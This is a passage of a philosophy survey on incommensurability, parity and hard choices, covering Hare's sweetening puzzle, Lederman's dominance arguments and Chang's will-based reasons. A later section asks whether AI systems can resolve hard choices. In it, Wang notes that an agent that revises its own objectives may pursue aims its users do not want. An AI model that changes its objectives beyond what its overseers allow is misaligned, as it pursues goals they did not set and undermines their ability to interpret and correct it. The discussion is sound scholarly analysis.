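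Another argument for X doesn't use weights. Let Z be a gamble that gives A on heads and B on tails. X is better than Z, because its prize is better however the coin lands. Z and Y both give an even chance of A or B, and differ only in which side of the coin brings which career. If that difference doesn't matter, Z and Y are equally good, so X is also better than Y. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, defends the general principle that a gamble is better than any gamble it stochastically dominates. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it gives at least as great a chance of something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize it gives a greater chance. X dominates Y, since X gives an even chance of something at least as good as A+ and Y gives no chance of that.

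In 2014 Miriam Schoenfield argued that you may choose either gamble, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. You already know that X's prize will not be better than Y's. If you looked at the coin you would have no preference, whichever side you saw, and it seems odd to have one only because you have not looked. Ryan Doody adds that Hare's reasoning can require you to choose an option that cannot turn out better and may turn out worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the coin is never tossed, in which case X gives A and Y gives A+. X's average lead is still about 0.2 at every weight, so by Hare's reasoning you should still choose X, although its prize is never better than Y's and is sometimes worse.

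People who decline the sugar have to say that Z and Y are not equally good, or that X can be better than Z without being better than Y. Doody argued in 2019 that theories that agree with them violate transitivity. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* (2021) uses Hare's puzzle to derive a broader impossibility result, that no decision theory for agents with incomplete rankings satisfies all of a handful of independently plausible constraints.

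The argument from peeking is weaker than it looks if a range of weights explains why the careers are unranked. Peeking tells you which of two trade-offs you face. Before you peek, the trade-offs offset each other, because the same weight applies on heads and tails, and X comes out ahead. Giving each option a separate interval also failed because scores rise and fall together. Rabinowicz rejects the principle that the peeking argument uses, and his model of parity suggests why. If the permissible preferences are exactly those with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, everyone with permissible preferences would prefer X. Someone who thinks the careers are unranked for some other reason can't use this reply, but still has to answer the argument from Z.

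### Mira's marbles

Philosophers who disagree about the sugar might still accept a weaker principle, which Harvey Lederman calls **Negative Dominance**. It holds that one gamble is better than another only if some possible prize of the first is better than some possible prize of the second. The principle does not decide between X and Y, because A+ is better than A, even though no result of the coin toss yields A+ from one gamble and A from the other.

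Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, forthcoming in *Oxford Studies in Epistemology*, describes Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. In the Hard Game, a coin decides which of these trades she makes. On average she gains one matchstick and one marble, which she would gladly accept as a gift, so it seems she should want to play. But Negative Dominance implies that she should not prefer to play, because she prefers neither possible outcome to what she has.

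Lederman at first thinks the appeal to averages is the obvious mistake, because the average doesn't show that Mira gets many matchsticks only when she loses marbles. It would also be odd for her to have no preference among her present holdings and the two trades but clearly prefer to let a coin choose between the trades, since she doesn't like coin flips for their own sake.

He then derives the same conclusion from weaker assumptions. One is that Mira values a gamble at its average when only marbles or only matchsticks are at stake. This is nearly true by definition, since she neither likes nor dislikes risk and values the tenth marble about as much as the fourth. Another is **Independence**, which says that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. In the steps below, (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and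 losing two marbles.

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good to Mira as what she has, and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By Independence, a roll of a four-sided die for these four prizes is also as good as what she has.
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both prizes are now better, so she prefers the roll to what she has.
4. The roll now gives (4, 0), (4, −4), (0, 4) or (−4, 4). An even chance of the two prizes with four matchsticks is as good as (4, −2), and an even chance of the two with four marbles is as good as (−2, 4).
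5. By Independence, the roll is as good as an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4), which is the Hard Game. So she prefers the Hard Game to what she has, contrary to Negative Dominance.

Mira must therefore give up Negative Dominance, Independence or her incomplete preferences. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proves that the conflict remains if she is averse to risk or values each extra marble less than the last. It also constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance but drops Independence. In this theory, stochastic dominance guarantees step 3, so the argument must fail at step 2 or step 5. This means that swapping part of a gamble for something equally good must sometimes change the value of the whole gamble.

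### Two people and one coin

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) make a similar argument against incomplete rankings without using Independence. Instead of one person who cares about two goods, they consider one coin toss that affects two people. They retitled the paper *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* in their April 2025 revision.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
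| Lottery 1 | Ann has law, Ben has music | Ann has music, Ben has law |
| Lottery 2 | Ann has improved law, Ben has law | Both have music |

The argument has five premises.

1. Negative Dominance holds for lotteries over how people's lives go.
2. If one lottery gives somebody a stochastically dominant prospect and gives everyone else an equally good one, it is better overall. This premise, which they call Personal Good, covers only lotteries in which each person has the same chance of existing.
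3. If two lives are incommensurable for a person, then two outcomes that differ only in which of those lives she has are also incommensurable.
4. If an outcome is incommensurable with two others, we can slightly improve or worsen somebody's life in it without changing that.
5. The ranking covers lotteries like the two in the table.

Suppose that law and music are incommensurable for Ann and for Ben. By premise 3, an outcome in which both have law and an outcome in which both have music are each incommensurable with an outcome in which one has law and the other music. By premise 4, this remains true if Ann's legal career is slightly better. (If it can only be made worse, a similar argument works.) No outcome of Lottery 2 is then better than any outcome of Lottery 1, so Lottery 2 is not better. But Ann has an even chance of law or music in Lottery 1 and an even chance of music or the improved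 legal career in Lottery 2, while Ben's chances are the same in both, so Lottery 2 is better by Personal Good.

The argument also works with nonexistence in place of music. It then threatens the view that a population with an added person can be neither better than, worse than, nor as good as the original. Some philosophers use this view to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

A critic might attack premise 3 by saying that equality makes two legal careers better than one of each. Tarsney and colleagues answer that improving an outcome of Lottery 1 instead brings the conflict back. Egalitarians have a further reason to reject Personal Good, since it considers each person's chances and ignores how equal their lives turn out to be. Bader has said in conversation that he would give up Personal Good. But the egalitarian reason is unrelated to incommensurability, and Tarsney and colleagues think that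 believers in incomplete rankings would more naturally reject Negative Dominance.

They suggest a replacement, on which one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the one is better than some outcome of the other. These outcomes can differ from one completion to another. The two job offers fit this principle because at every weight at least one of them is better than the present job. The better-paid job is better at any weight above about 0.43, and the more fulfilling job is better at any weight below about 0.57. The replacement is especially natural if incommensurability is really vagueness, because it is then determinate that some prize is better but indeterminate which. Defenders of parity can say something similar, since everyone with permissible preferences would want the gamble, though because of different prizes. Someone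 who thinks that no standard of any kind underlies an unranked pair has no such explanation.

There is independent evidence against accepting both Personal Good and Negative Dominance without restriction. Suppose a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, each two thirds as likely as the one before. In the first, one person has a bad life. In the second, that person has a good life and two new people have bad ones. In the third, those three have good lives and four new people have bad ones, and so on. Anyone who might exist then has a two-thirds chance of a good life if she does exist, yet in every outcome bad lives outnumber good ones by one. If we swap the good and bad lives, everyone's prospects become worse while every outcome becomes better. Personal Good favours the original gamble, but if we judge outcomes by total welfare, Negative Dominance rules out that verdict. Tarsney and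 colleagues grant that whichever principle we give up here loses some of its appeal in finite cases too, although their replacement for Negative Dominance also conflicts with Personal Good in this case.

They also grant that it seems backwards for principles about lotteries to settle whether an artist's life is better than a banker's. But anyone who gives up Negative Dominance must also give up a stronger principle of the same kind, which is needed to argue that you may decline the sugar because X's prize is never better than Y's. Schoenfield, Bales and his colleagues, and Doody would therefore have to defend their verdict in some other way, or give up Personal Good.

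## Settling hard choices by commitment, and whether an AI system may do it, from 2013

On Ruth Chang's account, someone who commits to music can avoid the money pump because her commitment gives her a new reason to refuse the next swap. Chang calls reasons that hold whatever anyone wills, such as law's higher income, **given reasons**. She thinks people can also create reasons by an act of will, which she calls **will-based reasons**. She offered this idea in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), partly to explain why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others have most reason to teach, and developed it in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013).

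Suppose Harry needs a kidney. If he is just the barista who makes your coffee, you have no special reason to give him one of yours, but if you are committed to him, you may have such a reason. Chang thinks that committing to Harry means willing his interests to be reasons for you. On her view, this is not a promise, because you can do it without anyone else knowing. It is not a belief either, because you can decide to commit to Harry but can't simply decide to believe something. She thinks the will can make something a reason in much the same way that you can give a word a meaning for yourself, for example by deciding that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting and insightful".

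### From parity to a decision

Someone choosing between law and music first weighs the given reasons. Law pays better and music is more fulfilling, and the two careers turn out to be on a par, so the given reasons have "run out", as Chang puts it. She then commits by willing that some feature of the musical career, such as playing with other people every day, be a reason for her to choose it. She may do this without consciously deciding to. With this reason added to the given ones, she may now have most reason to choose music.

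Chang does not put numbers on will-based reasons, but the two-careers example shows how strong they would have to be. Suppose a commitment adds a fixed number of points to music's score, whatever the weight on income.

| Commitment to music | Law's income | Law's lead at weight 0.4 | Law's lead at weight 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | −0.8 | +0.8 | On a par |
| Worth 0.5 | 8 | −1.3 | +0.3 | Still on a par |
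| Worth 1 | 8 | −1.8 | −0.2 | Most reason to choose music |
| Worth 1 | 8.5 | −1.6 | +0.1 | On a par again |

A weak commitment leaves the choice open, just as a small improvement does. A commitment can decide between the original careers only if it is worth more than 0.8 points.

Tossing a coin would also end the deliberation, but it would not change her reasons. If the coin came down for music and someone offered her the legal career the next day, she would have no more reason to refuse than before. Commitment also differs from discovering that music had been better all along, because then anyone with the same prospects who chose law would have made a mistake. A will-based reason exists only for the person who creates it, so someone else with the same two offers can commit to law and be equally right. Chang also distinguishes committing from drifting, as when a woman from a long line of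 lawyers goes into law without ever putting her will behind it.

### Can willing create a reason?

The comparison with "glig" is compatible with Chang's argument against the vagueness view, though the two seem to clash. She argued that stipulating an answer to a hard case leaves the question open. Someone who declares that banking is a better career than design is trying to settle how the given reasons compare, and Chang thinks no declaration can do that. A commitment adds a new reason for one option without changing how the given reasons compare. But she has to explain why the will can create a reason when it can't settle that comparison.

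A more modest theory would rely on a general principle that anyone who commits to something thereby has a reason to pursue it, just as anyone who punches somebody has a reason to make amends. The principle would then be the source of the reason, and the commitment would only trigger it. Chang replies that to commit is to will that something be a reason, and to will that your willing is what makes it one. If the principle were the source instead, people would acquire these reasons only by trying to do something impossible, which a clear-headed person could not attempt. This reply assumes her account of commitment, so a critic who thinks that commitments are intentions or plans can keep the principle, although Chang argues separately against those accounts.

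In later work, Chang looks for a deeper explanation of how we could create reasons at will. She argues in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that principles, social practices, human interests and values all fail to explain it. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (2021), she appeals to metaphysical grounding, the relation in which one thing holds in virtue of another. This makes the claim more exact, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that a reason can hold in virtue of an act of will.

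### What stops people from willing any reason they like

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that if reasons come from the will, a Mafioso could make it true that, all things considered, he should shoot his rival in the kneecaps. Chang answers that people can create will-based reasons only when their given reasons have run out or favour one option by an indeterminate amount. If the given reasons favour one option, will-based reasons can never reverse that. The Mafioso may end up with slightly more reason to shoot than he had before, but he still has most reason not to.

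Chang similarly accepts that a woman who has committed to a violent husband has less reason to leave him than she would have had without the commitment, though she still has most reason to leave. Many people will think that her commitment gives her no reason to stay.

Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, describes a case that neither limit rules out. Jane's given reasons for becoming a banker and for becoming a painter have run out. She then wills that the chance to disappoint poor loan applicants be a reason for choosing banking. Neither career is wrong, so nothing in Chang's theory prevents this reason from deciding the matter. Chang also holds that something can become a reason only if it could logically count in favour of the action, so that wearing red shoes cannot be a reason to donate a kidney. Schaab doubts that logic excludes the red shoes, and suspects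 that we rule them out by relying on our ordinary views about what is a reason for what.

The second limit also causes trouble in the two-careers example. When law's income is just below 10, the careers are on a par, but law leads by almost 2 points at a weight of 0.6. A commitment to music must therefore be worth about 2 points to settle the choice. Suppose it is worth 2.5, so that she has most reason to choose music. If one more dollar takes law's income above 10, the given reasons favour law, no commitment can reverse them, and she now has most reason to choose law. Chang's argument for parity assumed that a dollar cannot change the comparison between two careers in this way. Chang could say that commitments are never so strong, but then some choices between careers on a par would remain open however firmly a person committed.

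Schaab's main objection is that Chang makes commitments too easy to withdraw. If a reason can bind you, it must be possible to go against it. But Chang says we can undo a commitment simply by ceasing to will it, so a musician who decides to take a legal job seems to have cancelled her reason rather than violated it. Chang points out that leaving can still have bad effects, because other people may have come to rely on the commitment. Schaab replies that these effects provide new given reasons, but do not show that the commitment itself ever bound her. On Schaab's rival account, committing means holding yourself accountable, as another person might. You can then fail to do what you owe yourself without having released yourself from it. This account also excludes some immoral reasons, because in Schaab's view holding anyone accountable presupposes respect for everyone's equal standing.

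Chang's partial answer is that you can test whether a commitment persists by asking whether you still see the relevant facts as reasons. A musician who skips practice while still seeing the coming concert as a reason to practise has kept her commitment but failed to act on it. The objection is stronger when someone calmly decides to leave music, since it's hard to tell whether she is breaking her commitment or ending it.

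### Commitment without parity

In 2013 Chang allowed that given reasons might run out because two options are incomparable, although she thought there were good grounds to restrict will-based reasons to parity. Someone who believes in incomparability could therefore adopt most of her theory.

A vagueness theorist would have to change Chang's rule that will-based reasons can never reverse the given reasons. If "better career" is vague, law is better on every precisification that puts more than 0.5 of the weight on income. Under that rule, a commitment to music changes nothing on those precisifications, so it remains indeterminate which career she has most reason to choose. The vagueness theorist could instead hold only that a commitment cannot reverse a determinate verdict. A commitment worth 1 point would then settle the original choice, as it does for Chang.

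On the ignorance view, one career may be better than the other. If law is better, committing to music cannot make music the right choice, but it can still end her hesitation and protect her from a series of bad swaps. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons*, gives decisions a similar role without claiming that they create new reasons. An intention requires you to act consistently with it, but you may abandon it without a reason. Everyone in the debate can accept this much, but only a will-based reason would explain why a committed musician is right to refuse law, rather than merely consistent in refusing it.

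### Goodman's hard limits

If settling a hard choice means creating a reason, it is unclear whether a machine could do it. Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that it could not. Developers train machine-learning systems with functions that give each result a single number, like the reward functions described earlier. These functions rank every pair of results, so they cannot represent options on a par. Goodman concludes that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve.

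He also doubts that AI systems could learn what we value by watching us. In **inverse reinforcement learning**, a system infers from a person's behaviour which reward function she is maximising. Suppose Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet. If the desserts are on a par, the system cannot safely infer that she likes the pie at least as much as the sorbet, or predict that she would also choose pie with whipped cream over sorbet. Goodman adds that there may be no fact about her preference until she chooses. He cites psychological research in which people rank the same options differently depending on whether researchers ask them to choose or to name a price. This suggests that people often form preferences when asked, but it does not show that they also create reasons.

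Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that should be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness. One requires that a given score mean the same for both sexes, and another that strong candidates of both sexes receive the same average score. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that conditions like these generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman infers that some definitions are on a par, and that people must therefore commit to one before a machine can apply it.

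The proof shows that any system must sacrifice something, but this does not establish parity, because one sacrifice might still be clearly worse than another, or it might be vague which is worse. The argument about single numbers also does not cover every possible system, since one with several scoring functions could leave options unranked. But leaving a choice open is not committing, which leaves Goodman's claim that only people can commit.

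### Asking a human

In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices, then halt and wait for a person. Designers already involve people in various ways, for instance by requiring someone to launch an autonomous weapon or by letting someone abort its decision. Chang thinks the relation between the options permits a machine to toss a coin in cases of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness. She compares uncertain options to two black boxes, places incomparable ones outside the scope of rational choice, and holds that a vague concept can be tightened arbitrarily. Parity is the only case in which she thinks the relation never permits a coin toss.

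The philosopher Kangyu Wang disagrees in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2026). Wang thinks a coin toss is entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even if neither is better and they are not equal. It seems inappropriate for Sartre's pupil, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If that is right, whether we may toss a coin depends more on what is at stake than on which relation holds between the options. A designer who is unsure whether parity exists could still have the machine ask a person about important choices between options it cannot rank.

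Chang's reasons for asking go beyond getting a good result. In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer suggests that a machine that ignores parity will still do well in easy cases. Chang answers with the example of well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor and move to a particular city. These may not be bad choices, but a child who always complied would become the person the parents wanted. This concern is serious for an app that chooses people's careers, but much less so for a delivery robot choosing between two streets.

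A machine might try to avoid the interruption by predicting what the person would commit to. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said in February 2025 that a machine could make this prediction, but that machine and human values would diverge if the person did not actually commit. This follows from her theory, on which an accurate prediction that a woman would commit to music gives her no will-based reason to be a musician, since she has not willed anything. An accurate prediction might be good enough for someone who thinks that commitments only reveal or settle preferences.

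At Oxford, Chang leads a project to build systems of this kind with the robotics researcher Nick Hawes. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models and is funded by a grant from the UK's public research funder. The team includes Kit Fine, whose work on vagueness appears earlier in this report. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between two candidates and prompt the hiring committee to clarify which values matter most. The committee's answer would shape both the decision and the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also prototyping an app that uses a language model to guide people through their own hard choices and elicit a commitment. The description sets out aims and methods but gives no test results.

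The hiring example raises a difficulty for Chang's theory. Will-based reasons exist only for the person who creates them, and members of a committee may commit to different things. The committee would need a vote or some other procedure to decide, and that procedure's authority would not come from anyone's private act of will.

### Robots without authority, and AI that changes its objectives

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), agree with Goodman that machines cannot commit. People create reasons when they make promises or contracts, because they have an authority over themselves that others should respect. A robot ends up doing one thing rather than another, but its choice creates no reasons because it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy. This seems right about present robots if commitment is what Chang says it is. If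 an intention is enough, as on Broome's account, then a machine that reliably kept to its earlier selections would have much of what matters in practice.

Wang objects to using a theory of reasons here because no known AI system responds to reasons. Wang instead defines resolving a hard choice as going from having no preference to having one through deliberation, without learning anything new about the options. Wang argues that current agents cannot recognise hard choices, and that a **Resolution Problem** would remain even if they could. To resolve a hard choice, an agent must change its own objectives, as people do when they reconsider what they want from life. Some systems can already modify their reward functions to a limited extent, but only under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. Wang therefore thinks that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives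 as autonomously as people do.

Wang does not conclude that we should build such agents. An agent that revises its objectives may pursue things its users do not want, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. People may also want to keep some trade-offs for themselves. Wang suggests one argument for building them, which is that an agent that picks at random is partly released from accountability, so if we want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, we need agents that can resolve them. Wang calls this a big "if". We could also hold the people who deployed the agent accountable for letting it pick at random.

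In the two-careers example, an agent that accepts every weight on income from 0.4 to 0.6 could resolve the choice by narrowing its range to 0.4 to 0.45, which makes music better at every remaining weight. It would never choose a career that was worse at every weight in the original range. But the new range would also settle other choices. A job that scores 7 on income and 5 on fulfilment would now lose to one that scores 5 and 7, although the agent's user had left that comparison open. If the same agent advised a million people, all of them would get advice that favoured fulfilment. Wang says that an agent could resolve hard choices by changing its objectives only within certain boundaries, but that those boundaries may be hard to draw. They are easy to draw here because we wrote the range down, but drawing them is much harder in a system that has no explicit weights.

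### Fast choices and commitments made in advance

Asking a person is impractical when choices come quickly. A self-driving car selects a path many times on each journey, usually by minimising a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Wang notes that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and be dangerous. Chang's proposal may allow a coin toss here, because she forbids one only when it is justified by how the options compare, and grants that saving time is a different kind of justification. But a car that tosses coins or applies its engineers' weights is making the choice itself, and Wang points out that nobody claims those weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

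People could instead commit in advance. Wang describes research on how far a donated liver should travel, in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation rules. Sharing livers over longer distances gives sicker patients better access but increases transport time. The researchers identified the rules that no other rule beat in every respect, and left the choice among these to policymakers. Policymakers can take as long as they need to choose a rule, and the algorithm can then use it to rank patients quickly whenever a liver arrives.

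Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that advance settings can serve as commitments. If a designer programs a robot always to prefer one option, the robot does not face a hard choice. The setting also creates new hard cases, as the last row of the earlier table shows. Giving music an extra point settles the choice between music and the original legal career, but the improved legal career is on a par with music again.

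A user could avoid new hard cases by committing to an exact weight, such as 0.45, which would give the robot a complete ranking. Chang's theory does not rule this out, since it allows general commitments as well as specific ones. But Laitinen and Sahlgren stress that hard choices arise one at a time, and few people could foresee everything that an exact weight would imply. A user might therefore delegate frequent, minor choices and ask the machine to report the important ones. This fits Wang's view that hard choices are most worth worrying about when an agent decides neither very often nor very fast.

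Designers are in a weaker position than users to settle hard choices by commitment. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare them to outsiders at a meeting, who may be able to rig the voting machine but cannot make the members' decision. Chang's own theory supports this, since a carmaker's commitment creates no reasons for its customers. A customer who chooses her own settings can settle a hard choice this way, but only if it affects nobody else. Her commitment to arriving early gives pedestrians no reason to accept a greater risk, so someone with authority over both must decide the trade-off between her time and their safety.

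## Whether incommensurability is only ignorance, from 2018

Tossing a coin, committing or asking someone else to commit makes sense if a hard choice has no right answer. If it has one that nobody has found, it would be better to look for it, or at least to estimate it. Chang gives Donald Regan as an example of a philosopher who thinks that one of two such options must be better or they must be equally good, however hard it is to tell which. Since 2018 other philosophers have defended this view in more detail. (Some reach a similar conclusion from the logic of the word "better".)

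### Three kinds of ignorance

Someone choosing between law and music may lack ordinary facts about the two careers, such as whether the law firm will survive or whether she will tire of touring. Jessica Flanigan and John Halstead compare this to having two carrots, one locked in a safe. We might say that we cannot compare their lengths, but either one is longer or they are equally long.

She might know all these facts and still not know how much income counts against fulfilment. She would then be ignorant about value, like someone who knows every detail of a lie but is unsure whether it was wrong.

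She might also not know where a vague word's boundary lies. If "better career" is vague and epistemicism is true, the way people use the phrase fixes an exact weight that nobody can know. She could then know everything about the careers, and as much as anyone can about what matters in a career, and still not know exactly where "better career" begins to apply.

The two-careers example already includes the careers' scores on income and fulfilment, so only the weight can be unknown. Suppose the correct weight on income is 0.46. Law, with an income score of 8, is then 0.32 points worse than music, and improved law, at 8.5, is still 0.09 points worse. Law would tie with music at an income score of about 8.70 and be better at 9. The first premise of the small-improvement argument, that neither career is better, is therefore false, but someone unsure of the weight can't tell.

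### If epistemicism is true

In 2018 Flanigan and Halstead argued that epistemicists should understand every small-improvement case this way. They assume, without defending either claim, that these cases are borderline cases of vague words and that epistemicism is true. They conclude that the options in these cases are comparable. Other options might still be incomparable for a different reason, as some people think profound artistic contemplation and base pleasure are.

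The conclusion does not follow immediately because, as Broome pointed out, an epistemicist could believe in a zone of incomparable pairs whose sharp boundaries nobody can locate. Flanigan and Halstead give two arguments against combining epistemicism with incomparability.

The first concerns ties. As with Broome's hard zone, no career in this zone can tie with music, so anyone who believed in the zone would know that law and music are not equally good, however much law pays. But Flanigan and Halstead think that even after a full inquiry we might be unsure whether two artists are equally creative. This will not persuade people who find the small-improvement argument convincing, since they are already confident that such pairs are not exactly equal.

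The second argument starts from plain words such as "creative". According to epistemicists, there is an exact point at which an artist starts to count as creative. Suppose Elton, a musician, is just above this point and Freddie, a singer, is just below it. Then Elton is creative and Freddie is not, so Elton is more creative. But they are so close, and creative in such different ways, that the pair looks like a hard case. The supposed zone therefore contains pairs in which one artist is more creative. It also seems that a small improvement would make Freddie exactly as creative as Elton, and one exact tie is enough to eliminate the zone.

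The same argument counts against parity, since Chang would presumably say that Elton and Freddie are on a par. The argument assumes only epistemicism about ordinary words and the principle that something with a quality has more of it than something without it, so it doesn't depend on hard comparisons being borderline cases of "better".

That principle can fail if goodness has several dimensions and a range of weights is reasonable. Suppose a career is good if and only if it scores at least 5.5 at every weight on income from 0.4 to 0.6. Law is then good, since its lowest score is 5.6. A career that scores 3 on income and 9 on fulfilment is not good, because it scores 5.4 when the weight on income is 0.6. But when that weight is 0.4, it scores 6.6 and law scores 5.6, so law is not better than it.

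Flanigan and Halstead discuss a similar exception, Gustafsson's view that some lives are "blank", meaning neither good, bad nor neutral, and that a good life need not be better than a blank one. They reply that this view is controversial and that their principle need only hold for some of the things we compare. But someone who accepts a range of weights can reject the principle wherever several dimensions count. That person would have to say that a good career may be no better than one that is not good, which many people will find hard to accept.

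### Forrester's defence

Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, defends the view that all goods are commensurable and that some pairs appear incommensurable only because we do not know how they compare.

One of Forrester's two arguments is that his rivals posit structure that they do not explain. They hold that if we order legal careers by income, there is a stretch in which law is neither better than music, nor worse, nor equally good, at least not determinately. They then need to explain why the stretch begins and ends where it does. Forrester thinks it would be a mistake to answer that our use of "better" fixes its boundaries, because a change in how people talk cannot make one career better than another. A vagueness theorist can reply that such a change would affect only what the sentence "law is better" means, not which career is better, just as calling hills "mountains"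 would not make them taller.

Forrester also has to explain what makes one weight correct, although his rivals, who accept a range of weights, have to explain what sets the range's two ends.

Forrester's second argument is that only ignorance can explain the scope of apparent incommensurability. The edges of the stretch look blurred, as we should expect if our knowledge diminishes gradually. Some people explain the middle of the stretch by incommensurability and only the edges by vagueness. Forrester replies that their description of the evidence assumes their theory. The only evidence is that the careers seem to be neither equally good nor better or worse than each other, and ignorance can explain both the middle and the edges. This reply is less effective against someone who explains both by vagueness.

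### Do we know our own tastes?

Chang chose the example of coffee and tea because you are the authority on your own tastes. She accepts that you can be wrong about small differences, since an extra grain of sugar may make a drink sweeter even if you cannot taste it. But the difference between a sharp coffee and a fragrant tea is easy to taste, and you still judge that neither is better.

Forrester argues that cases like this are not counterexamples. Whether it is better to drink the tea depends on more than how it tastes now, including how it affects other people and your own later welfare. Even an egoist cannot know all of this, because memory and foresight are limited. This reply protects his claim about goodness but leaves open whether one drink simply tastes better to you.

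An epistemicist might answer that people do not have complete authority even about how things seem to them. The University of Leeds paper *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries* supports this with an example. Suppose you can always confidently know whether some curtains look red to you. In a borderline case, you can confidently know neither that they look red nor that they don't, so it follows both that they don't and that they do. One way out of this contradiction is to deny that you can always know how the curtains look to you. "Tastes better to me" is probably vague as well, so in some cases you may be unable to tell whether one drink tastes better to you than another. This shows that ignorance about your own tastes is possible, but it does not show that the coffee and the tea are an example of it.

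Chang's example of the committee that compares two philosophers' talent does not depend on personal taste. The members study all the philosophers' work, consult experts around the world and argue at length. She says that they are then not uncertain, and that their careful inquiry is positive evidence that neither philosopher is better. She thinks such judgements are common, so an epistemicist must explain why people repeatedly make the same mistake.

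The epistemicist can plausibly explain why people mistake ignorance for incommensurability. Failing to find something after a careful search is good evidence that it is not there only if the search would have found it. The committee can establish that one philosopher is more original and the other clearer, but reading more of their work will not show the members how much originality counts against clarity. They would reach the same verdict whether no exact weight existed or one existed that they could not discover. Still, Chang can point out that nobody concludes that neither carrot is longer when one is locked in a safe. The epistemicist has to add that people can imagine how they would measure the carrot but not how they would measure talent, and so they take the lack of a method to mean that there is no answer.

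Ignorance is also a poor explanation of why people remain undecided about what to do. Suppose someone thinks the correct weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Law and music then have the same expected score. Improved law has a 65% chance of being better than music and scores 0.25 points higher on average, so she should choose it. Many people say they would still be torn. Either they are overlooking the value of the improvement, or they have no exact probabilities for the weights, in which case the ignorance view has to allow for imprecision.

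### What would make one weight correct?

Vagueness theorists object that nothing seems to make one exact weight correct. Notes for a philosophy seminar at NYU contain the same objection about the smallest number of grains that can make a heap. They also give Williamson's reply to the related worry that the way people use a word might neither support nor oppose applying it to something. He says falsehood is the default in such cases, so if the word is "heap", the thing is not a heap.

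This reply does not carry over easily to comparisons. Suppose that use is evenly balanced on whether law is better than music, and on whether music is better than law, both when law pays 8 and when it pays 8.5. If all these claims are false by default, neither career is better at either income, although law at 8.5 is better than law at 8. All the premises of the small-improvement argument are then true. An epistemicist therefore has to say that use is evenly balanced at no more than one income, or that the default cannot settle each comparison separately. The notes also raise the question of whether defaulting to falsehood can break every tie. Two almost identical pieces of land may have an equal claim to the name "Kilimanjaro", and two neighbouring weights seem to be in the same position.

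Domosławski (2022) defends and refines the epistemicist account of what fixes the meanings of words, including moral words. Someone who follows Forrester could instead say that the weight is a fact about value that does not depend on how people talk, but an exact weight that nothing explains looks just as arbitrary.

Parfit thinks that no scale exists on which we could weigh a pain's length against its intensity, and that five minutes of ecstasy could not be exactly 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. He traces the opposite view to what he calls the Linear Model, on which a thing's goodness is like a position on a line. If the better of two things smoothly deteriorates until it is the worse one, this model implies that at some moment they are exactly equal. Parfit thinks this is impossible if the two are very different in kind. He therefore thinks that comparisons between such things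 would remain imprecise even if we knew all the facts.

An epistemicist who believes in an exact weight will disagree about the facts. They can say that a moment of exact equality is hard to believe in for the same reason as a last hair that separates bald from not bald, which is that we cannot find it. Parfit also asks us to imagine someone who thinks that Einstein and Bach cannot be compared, and who then notices that Bach was a greater genius than many bad scientists. That person would conclude that some comparisons are possible, but would not start to think that Einstein and Bach might be precisely equal. This describes well how people think, but they would probably think the same way if there were an exact ranking they could not know.

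### Why borderline truths might be unknowable

Williamson argues that knowledge requires a **margin for error**, meaning that you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong. Someone who guesses correctly that a crowd contains exactly 20,000 people does not know it, because she would have made the same guess if there had been 20,001.

When a word is vague, the risk of error comes from the word itself. If people had used "better career" slightly differently, its boundary would have shifted slightly without anyone noticing. Suppose that use fixes the weight at 0.49, so that music is better by 0.08 points, and someone says that music is better. If use had fixed the weight at 0.51, she would have said the same words just as confidently, and they would have been false, so she is right only by luck. Vecsey (2012) explains in *On the Epistemic Status of Borderline Cases* that this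 ignorance is more than a lack of relevant information, because for Williamson borderline truths are unknowable in principle.

Other epistemicists explain the ignorance differently. Roy Sorensen appeals to truths that nothing makes true. In *Knowledge within the margin for error* (2007), Williamson replied that Sorensen had criticized the wrong margin for error principles.

Wright objects in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that Williamson's account at best explains too little, because it gives no plausible explanation of our ignorance throughout the borderline region. In the two-careers example, if the weight is 0.49 and law's income is 9.9, law is better by 0.85 points, a large lead compared with the 0.08 points above. Yet this should also be a borderline case, since law would be behind at a weight of 0.4. Williamson would have to say that the weight could easily have been 0.4, but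 a slight change in how people talk probably would not move it so far.

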